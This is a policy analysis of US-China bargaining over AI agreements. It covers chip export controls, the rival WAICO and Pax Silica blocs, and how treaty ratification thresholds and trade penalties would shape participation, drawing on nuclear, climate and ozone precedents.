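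China's wish to stay on good terms with Trump probably best explains what it did in November. It accounts for the airport welcome and the early minerals extension, neither of which reduces the risk of an AI accident. Fear of accidents better explains why the talks are about incidents and model testing. The two motives would be easier to tell apart if the trade truce collapsed. China would then have little reason to continue the AI talks if it mainly wanted to please Trump, but more if it was worried about accidents.

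### Why chips are hard to bargain over

China wants chips and the United States controls them, so they seem an obvious thing to trade. Another problem with the "chips for safety" exchange described earlier is that each side would need an assurance the other can't easily give.

China would need to believe that the chips will keep coming. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of the H200, and by the end of May 2026 it had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Less than six months later it restricted rented computing power. Washington can argue that the new rule closes a loophole and does not affect licensed sales, but to Beijing it shows that access granted by one part of the American government can shrink when another part wins a policy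 dispute. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said mildly that different US agencies have "different practices".

The United States has the reverse problem, because it can't take back a chip it has sold, while a Chinese promise about safety could lapse the following year and Washington might not find out. Washington also doubts that the chips will stay with approved users. Khaleej Times reports that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October despite being on an American export blacklist. If Washington eased its controls in response to a threat, Beijing would learn that threats work and could ask for a better chip next.

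Suppose Washington would lose 4 by easing the chip controls and gain 6 if China kept its safety commitments. Suppose China would lose 3 from those commitments and gain 5 from lasting access to the chips. Each would gain a net 2 if both kept the deal. But Washington will agree only if it thinks China is at least 67% likely to keep its word, and China will agree only if it thinks Washington is at least 60% likely to do so. If each puts the other's likelihood at 50%, they make no deal.

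The two governments could reduce the problem by exchanging a little at a time. If they divided the same deal into ten steps, Washington would lose only 0.4 if China broke its promise at the first. China would save 0.3 by skipping its part of that step, but would lose the 1.8 it stood to gain from the other nine. Cheating becomes tempting again at the last step, so this works best if neither side knows when the exchange will end.

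Rented computing power suits this kind of exchange better than sold chips, because the data centre's operator can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. The November rule could help, since it created a licence that Washington might grant for a few months at a time. China would have good reason to dislike this, because its companies could lose access halfway through training a model.

Chinese companies have already gained some access to US chip policymaking through quiet contact, without anyone threatening to leave a meeting. In early 2026 Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the conditions that Washington planned to attach to H200 sales, and an Nvidia lawyer passed their views on to American officials. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department changed anything as a result.

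The trade truce is already extended for short periods at a time. China's latest suspension of its minerals ban lasts until 27 January 2027, so Beijing can let it expire if Washington tightens its chip controls again. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University calls this a "re-escalation switch". Short terms limit what each side can lose by trusting the other, but they create frequent occasions for a breakdown. Two of these occasions come in January, when a new Congress takes office. Its Democratic majority is likely to press for stricter chip controls, whatever Trump has told Xi.

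## What would the United States or China lose by staying out of an AI agreement?

The United States and China can each threaten to stay out of an AI agreement that other governments are negotiating. The strength of the threat depends on what the others could achieve without that country and on what that country would lose by staying out. Both depend on the kind of agreement and its rules on who must join.

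### What the others could do without them

The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement would therefore cover about 25% of that computing power without the United States, about 85% without China, and about 10% without either. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index similarly found that the two countries together had nine-tenths of the world's computing capacity, according to Quartz.

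These shares are rough. They match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, whose data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. A supercomputer's location also doesn't determine who uses it, since Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad. But no plausible correction would make either country a minor participant.

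The effect of the United States or China staying out would depend on how the members' efforts combine. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett explains that some problems need every country to hold back, some need as much total effort as possible, and some need only a common standard that most countries find convenient to follow.

A limit on frontier development, meaning work on the most capable AI systems, is effective only if everyone capable of that work holds back. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind American ones, and the United States accepts a limit but China does not. The Chinese developers reach the limit nine months later, or somewhat later if they have less computing power, and then pass it. The agreement covers 85% of the computing power but only delays development beyond the limit. If instead China accepts the limit and the United States does not,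 there is hardly any delay, because the Americans were going to pass it first. Washington would also be unlikely to stop while Beijing continued, so if China stayed out, the agreement would probably lose both countries.

Sharing incident reports can work without the United States or China because each report is useful by itself. People all over the world use American models, so Brazil or India could report a failure that American officials had kept quiet about. The members would still not hear about accidents inside American and Chinese laboratories, which may be the most important ones. Standards can also work without a great power if its companies want to sell to the members. An American company that offers its models in the European Union has to follow the EU's AI Act, although the United States had no vote on it.

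If the United States or China stays out of a standards agreement, it risks having its companies follow rules it did not write. If it stays out of an incident-reporting scheme, it misses some early warnings. The main loss from staying out of an agreement to limit frontier AI is the rival's restraint, but only if the rival won't hold back alone. If the other countries would hold back anyway, it can keep building and still benefit from the added safety.

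### The Shanghai organisation and Pax Silica

Each of the two powers now leads a group it could turn to if it left a wider negotiation. China's is the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, whose 29 original signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. None of the 29 belongs to the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve its founding agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, the state broadcaster Vesti reported.

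WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation whose stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Kazakh news site Zakon.kz reported that it deals only with civilian AI. Its declared aims are to share technology, narrow the gap between countries and develop common standards, rather than to limit what members may build.

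The material benefits of joining are unclear. Global Times lists 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. But China has offered these to developing countries generally, so a government might get them without joining. A founding member gets an early say in the organisation's standards, and perhaps some of its offices. Kazakhstan has proposed hosting the first meeting and a regional office for Central Asia, according to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026).

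Pax Silica, the American group, had 25 signatories after Italy joined in July, including Japan, South Korea, Australia, Germany and the EU. Members have access to shared investment opportunities, and Washington hopes to draw them into joint projects and export controls. The funding offered so far is modest. In July the State Department invited applications for three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each, Tanner and colleagues report, beginning with a system to speed up trusted shipments through Panama's ports. Closer ties with the country that designs the best AI chips are probably worth more to most members, but the group's declaration is nonbinding and doesn't guarantee them access to those chips.

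WAICO and Pax Silica are reasonable alternatives to a UN agreement for some purposes. If WAICO's members adopt Chinese technical standards and build on Chinese open models, Beijing will have much of what it could hope to win in a UN negotiation over standards. Pax Silica lets Washington organise supply chains without going through the UN. Neither group can replace an agreement to limit frontier AI, because such an agreement would most need to restrain the United States and China, and each group includes only one of them.

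### The threat to exclude Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI partnership, including the members of Pax Silica. According to The Indian Express's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, the draft warned them that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives". The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and did not name China.

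This was a threat to exclude. The demand was clear and the penalty was losing a seat, but the draft was undated and Reuters could not find out when Washington meant to send it.

Washington does not appear to have sent the letter. It was still unsent on 7 September, according to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026). Three days later, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) reported no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received such a demand. But Paul Kapur, the U.S. assistant secretary of state for the region, expressed concern about the double membership on a visit to Astana in late August, according to Azattyq Asia, which cited the news site Cronos.Asia.

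By late October the State Department was making the same argument in public. It said countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). The word "substantively" gives both sides a way out. Kazakhstan, for example, could keep its name on the Shanghai agreement, send a junior official to the meetings and say it was not substantively engaged.

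Kazakhstan has kept both memberships. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that Kazakh officials did not comment publicly on the draft in the days after the Reuters report, but that on 18 August the country's academy of sciences agreed with China's to build an AI platform for research. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then told Xinhua, without mentioning the letter, that AI should not become a tool of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure" and that his country's approach was in line with China's. Kazakhstan's American projects also continued. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* describes an initial agreement that Kazakh companies signed on 2 October for a data centre with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia.

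A simple calculation shows why Kazakhstan might stay in both Pax Silica and WAICO. If its place in Pax Silica is worth 5 and its place in WAICO is worth 4, it would choose Pax Silica if it had to, but it doesn't have to choose yet. By staying in both, it gets 4 for certain and another 5 if Washington doesn't exclude it from Pax Silica. It should therefore leave WAICO only if it thinks the chance of exclusion is above 80%, and an unsent letter is unlikely to persuade it of that.

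Washington could make a much stronger threat by tying chip export licences to Kazakhstan's choice. According to RUSI, both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first was late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Kazakhstan also hopes to install 100,000 advanced processors in a planned $10 billion data centre. If Washington put another 10 units' worth of chip licences at stake, Kazakhstan should leave WAICO once the chance of punishment passed about 27%. However, this threat is harder to believe than the weaker one, because if Washington carried it out, American companies would lose a large customer and Washington might lose some of the critical minerals it wanted from Kazakhstan.

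Singapore may be a better test. It belongs to Pax Silica and has said it is considering joining WAICO. The United States would find it awkward to expel such a close technology partner, but if it let Singapore belong to both, it could hardly expel Kazakhstan.

The draft may still have influenced governments that had not yet decided. As of 22 October, no other Pax Silica signatory had followed Kazakhstan into WAICO. This is weak evidence, since most of the other signatories are American allies that might never have joined a Chinese organisation. Governments that belong only to WAICO seem unworried. Indonesia wants to belong to both groups, and Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, said in August that his country wanted access to American chips and to cheaper Chinese models.

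### Joining a group one would rather not have

Governments sometimes join an agreement even though they preferred the world before it existed. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber explained this in *Ruling the World* (2000) by what he called go-it-alone power. A group of states has this power if it can proceed without another state and thereby deprive that state of the status quo.

Suppose a country's benefit is 5 when there is no agreement. If other countries form one without it, its companies lose customers and its benefit falls to 2. Joining late would raise it to 3, so the country joins. It is still worse off than it was at the start, though an observer might conclude from its joining that everyone benefits. Gruber's examples include Mexico, which sought a free trade deal with the United States after Canada had obtained one. Mexico could refuse to join, but it could no longer return to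 the situation in which neither it nor Canada had special access to the American market.

A boycott threat is useless against a group with go-it-alone power, because staying out hurts only the state that stays out. The United States probably has such power over many smaller countries when it distributes access to chips and models. Quartz reported that in June 2026 the G7 discussed a plan to offer American AI systems only to trusted allies. Under such a plan, a government that had been buying these systems freely would have reason to seek trusted status, even if it disliked the plan.

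Neither the United States nor China has go-it-alone power over the other in negotiations over restraint. That power comes from being able to withhold something from outsiders, such as access to a market, and a promise not to build something doesn't withhold anything from them. If the United States and its allies stopped frontier development, China would not be worse off for staying outside, and it would face less competition.

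Large states that dislike a group also have an option that Mexico lacked, which Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). Dissatisfied governments can complain and threaten to leave while using a different institution to challenge the current one. They may move the issue to another existing body, which Morse and Keohane call regime shifting, or set up a new one, which they call competitive regime creation. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty used regime shifting when they took the issue from Geneva to the General Assembly. China did something close to competitive regime creation with WAICO, though it presents the organisation as supporting the UN.

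A threat to set up a rival body can win concessions only while other countries think they might still prevent it. In 2025 China could perhaps have asked for changes elsewhere in return for shelving its proposal. Now that 38 countries have signed, that would be difficult, and China must instead prove the organisation's value. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that Beijing has to court other countries to build its coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. That gives what he calls "swing countries" some bargaining power over both.

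### Naming the states that must join

Treaty drafters can decide in advance how much one state's absence will matter. The most drastic way is to name states that must all ratify before the treaty takes effect, which lets any one of them block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear test explosions, names the 44 countries that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time.

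Britain, China, Russia and other governments wanted a strict rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test. India objected that the list was a way to pressure it, and blocked the text in Geneva, where the negotiators worked by consensus. Australia therefore took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the list still let India block the treaty's entry into force.

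Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be in the same position as the United States. A government that privately welcomes the delay does not have to defend it, because it can always point to other countries that have not joined.

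Despite the list, most governments that signed the treaty have behaved as though it were binding, and nuclear tests have become rare. But the list gave the 44 states little reason to join. A holdout loses nothing by waiting, since the treaty's formal limits bind nobody until the holdout ratifies, and it gains a veto that it could try to trade for concessions.

A shorter list of states that had to ratify would have been safer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other signatories. It entered into force in 1970, even though France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992.

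A treaty limiting frontier AI could take effect only once both the United States and China ratify it, with no other country's ratification required. This would give each of them a veto, but that would matter little because the limit would be weak if either stayed out. Each government could also ratify without the risk of being bound alone. The same requirement would be a mistake in a treaty on incident reports, because it would let either government block reporting that other countries could usefully do without them.

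### Counting shares instead of names

Drafters can also require a minimum level of participation without naming specific countries. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. No single country could block it, but after President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries could reach 55% only if Russia ratified. The United States had produced 36% of those emissions and Russia 17%.

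When the United States left the Kyoto Protocol, Russia gained an effective veto, because the protocol could no longer reach its ratification threshold without Russia. Russia used this position to win concessions. In 2001 the other governments almost doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. By 2004 countries with 44% of the emissions counted toward the threshold had ratified. That May the EU, which badly wanted the protocol to take effect, settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the EU's flexibility would help speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November, bringing the share to nearly 62%, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

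Drafters of an AI treaty could count computing power in the same way. Based on the UN panel's figures, if every other country joined, the drafters' choice of threshold would determine which of the two countries could block the treaty.

| Share of computing power required | Possible without the United States? | Possible without China? | Possible without both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
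| More than 10%, up to 25% | Yes | Yes | No |
| More than 25%, up to 85% | No | Yes | No |
| More than 85% | No | No | No |

A 55% requirement, which worked for climate, would give the United States a veto but not China, and Chinese negotiators would notice. A 90% requirement would give both a veto, though the two could only just meet it by themselves. At 95%, a few middle-sized countries acting together could also block the treaty. Requiring the United States and China by name would also give each a veto, without depending on exact shares.

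Computing power is also harder to count than emissions. Governments can hide data centres, and the figures may be out of date before all the parliaments have voted. The Kyoto Protocol avoided outdated figures by fixing each country's share of emissions at its 1990 level. Using a fixed date for AI would stop countries from building more data centres to gain leverage, but within a few years it might give a veto to a country that no longer mattered much, or deny one to a country that had become important.

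A minimum threshold does help with another fear, that of being one of only a few countries bound by a limit. A government that would accept the limit if most others did can ratify early without that risk, because it has no obligations until enough others have joined.

### Making absence expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required members to stop importing those chemicals from countries outside the protocol within a year of its entry into force. Later, members had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and it would lose more with each country that joined.

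Every UN member state has since joined the ozone agreement. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992, probably in large part because of the trade limits. The limits put less pressure on China and India, whose home markets were big enough to support their own production. Both governments held out for money. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Holding out worked because the agreement would eventually have failed if countries with 2 billion people had ignored it.

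Governments had reasons to join the Montreal Protocol besides its trade limits. Rich countries expected to save far more from avoided skin cancers than they would spend on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and chemical companies such as DuPont were ready to sell the substitutes. The trade limits did not have to push governments into something they thought was against their interests, but getting them to accept a limit on frontier AI might require that.

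A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so countries outside the agreement may doubt that members will go through with it. Barrett argued in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997) and later in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that members will carry out the ban only if it leaves them better off than continuing to trade. A ban can leave them better off if factories would otherwise move to countries outside the agreement and undo the members' work, which economists call leakage. The number of countries already in the agreement also matters.

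A country loses more by staying out as more countries join. Suppose there are 20 identical countries, and treaty members do not trade with outsiders. Joining costs each country 5, and trade between any two is worth 0.5 to each. If 14 others have joined, a country loses 7 by staying out. It would lose 7.5 by joining, because it would bear the cost of 5 and give up 2.5 in trade with the five countries still outside, so it stays out. If 15 others have joined, it loses 7.5 by staying out and 7 by joining, so it joins, which gives the remaining countries even more reason to follow. If the treaty takes effect only after 16 countries have ratified it, the loss of trade will draw in all the others. If it takes effect after only eight, it could collapse.

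This is why Barrett treats the participation threshold and the trade penalty as one design. The threshold ensures that the treaty has enough members for the penalty to work. If the threat of the penalty is effective enough, members never have to impose it.

The countries in an AI agreement would differ greatly. A coalition that included the United States could credibly threaten to cut off a small outsider, because its members would lose little trade and might prevent a developer from moving there. A coalition that cut off the United States would lose access to American chips, cloud services and models. If that access were worth 8 to the members, and the reduced danger from American developers were worth only 2, the United States would not believe the threat.

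China falls between these cases. The United States already restricts its access to advanced chips, so those restrictions give China no new reason to join, though an offer to lift them could. China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths, which the makers of chips and data centre equipment need. It mined nearly 70% of the world's rare earths in 2025, according to Azattyq Asia.

### Three proposals for AI

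*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and others, comes closest to the Montreal model. It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Inspectors would check whether a country's regulation of civilian AI met agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries specialised chips or other inputs.

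If China stayed out, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could still withhold chips and the machines for making them. The import ban would be much harder, because Chinese factories use AI to design, inspect and ship a very wide range of products, and a full ban would amount to ending most trade with China. If the United States stayed out, the others would face a worse version of the problem described above, because they would lose the main source of the chips they were supposed to withhold.

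Supporters of certification can reply that the members need not ban everything. They could start with AI models and online services, which would cost them less to refuse. This narrower ban would be a more believable threat but a smaller penalty. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar choice. They had planned to consider banning goods made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them, and in 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible. Customs officers cannot tell which solvent cleaned a circuit board by inspecting it, and they would have the same difficulty telling which AI model designed it.

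The plan would probably work best on mid-sized countries. It is partly modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that don't meet them. Banks treat listed countries with suspicion, and many governments have changed their laws to get off a list. The task force has never listed the United States or China.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) pays more attention to who controls the chips. It proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use hardware controls to keep outsiders from undercutting them. The group could begin without China, and the promised benefits would give smaller countries something to lose by staying out. But the group could safely restrain its developers only while it stayed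 ahead. If Chinese developers were catching up with chips of their own, each further month of caution would shrink the group's lead, and Beijing could wait rather than join. The plan could not work without the United States, because its allies have neither enough leading developers to regulate nor control over most chip designs.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, want a much stricter agreement. Aaron Scher and colleagues published a draft in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than developers had used for leading models years earlier. Members would register all but the smallest clusters of AI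 chips, accept monitoring and stop research that could lead to superintelligence.

If both countries joined, the coalition would control nearly all the important hardware and could keep it from everyone else. If China stayed out, joining would require the United States to halt its own industry while a rival continued, so it would probably stay out too. If the United States stayed out, the rest of the world could not stop it, because it has three quarters of the computing power by the UN panel's estimate. The researchers themselves say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

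The draft provides for action against states that keep building dangerous AI, from sanctions up to disabling their hardware. Critics can fairly object that nobody would believe a coalition's threat to disable a nuclear power's hardware, because bombing Chinese or American data centres could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people.

A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone might still consider even a terrible war the lesser evil, so its threat would be credible if the other side knew what it believed. But if both governments were convinced, neither would want to build the system, and they would hardly need to threaten each other. The threat matters most between the two powers when only one of them is convinced. The other would then probably see talk of extinction as an excuse to hold back a competitor, and so doubt the threat. The provision seems more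 useful against smaller states, which the two powers could stop together with much less risk.

None of the three proposals could achieve much without the United States, and all three would become much weaker if China refused for long. A more modest design would let members respond when a great power stays out. France and Italy did not accept the limits on smaller warships in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, so Britain, the United States and Japan added a clause letting each of them build more if an outsider's new ships threatened its security. An AI treaty could likewise suspend its limits once an outsider trained a model above a certain size. Governments would find it safer to join, and the outsider would know that training such a model would free its rivals to do the same. Members would need a way to detect the training run, though, and a nervous government could use a false alarm as an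 excuse to leave.
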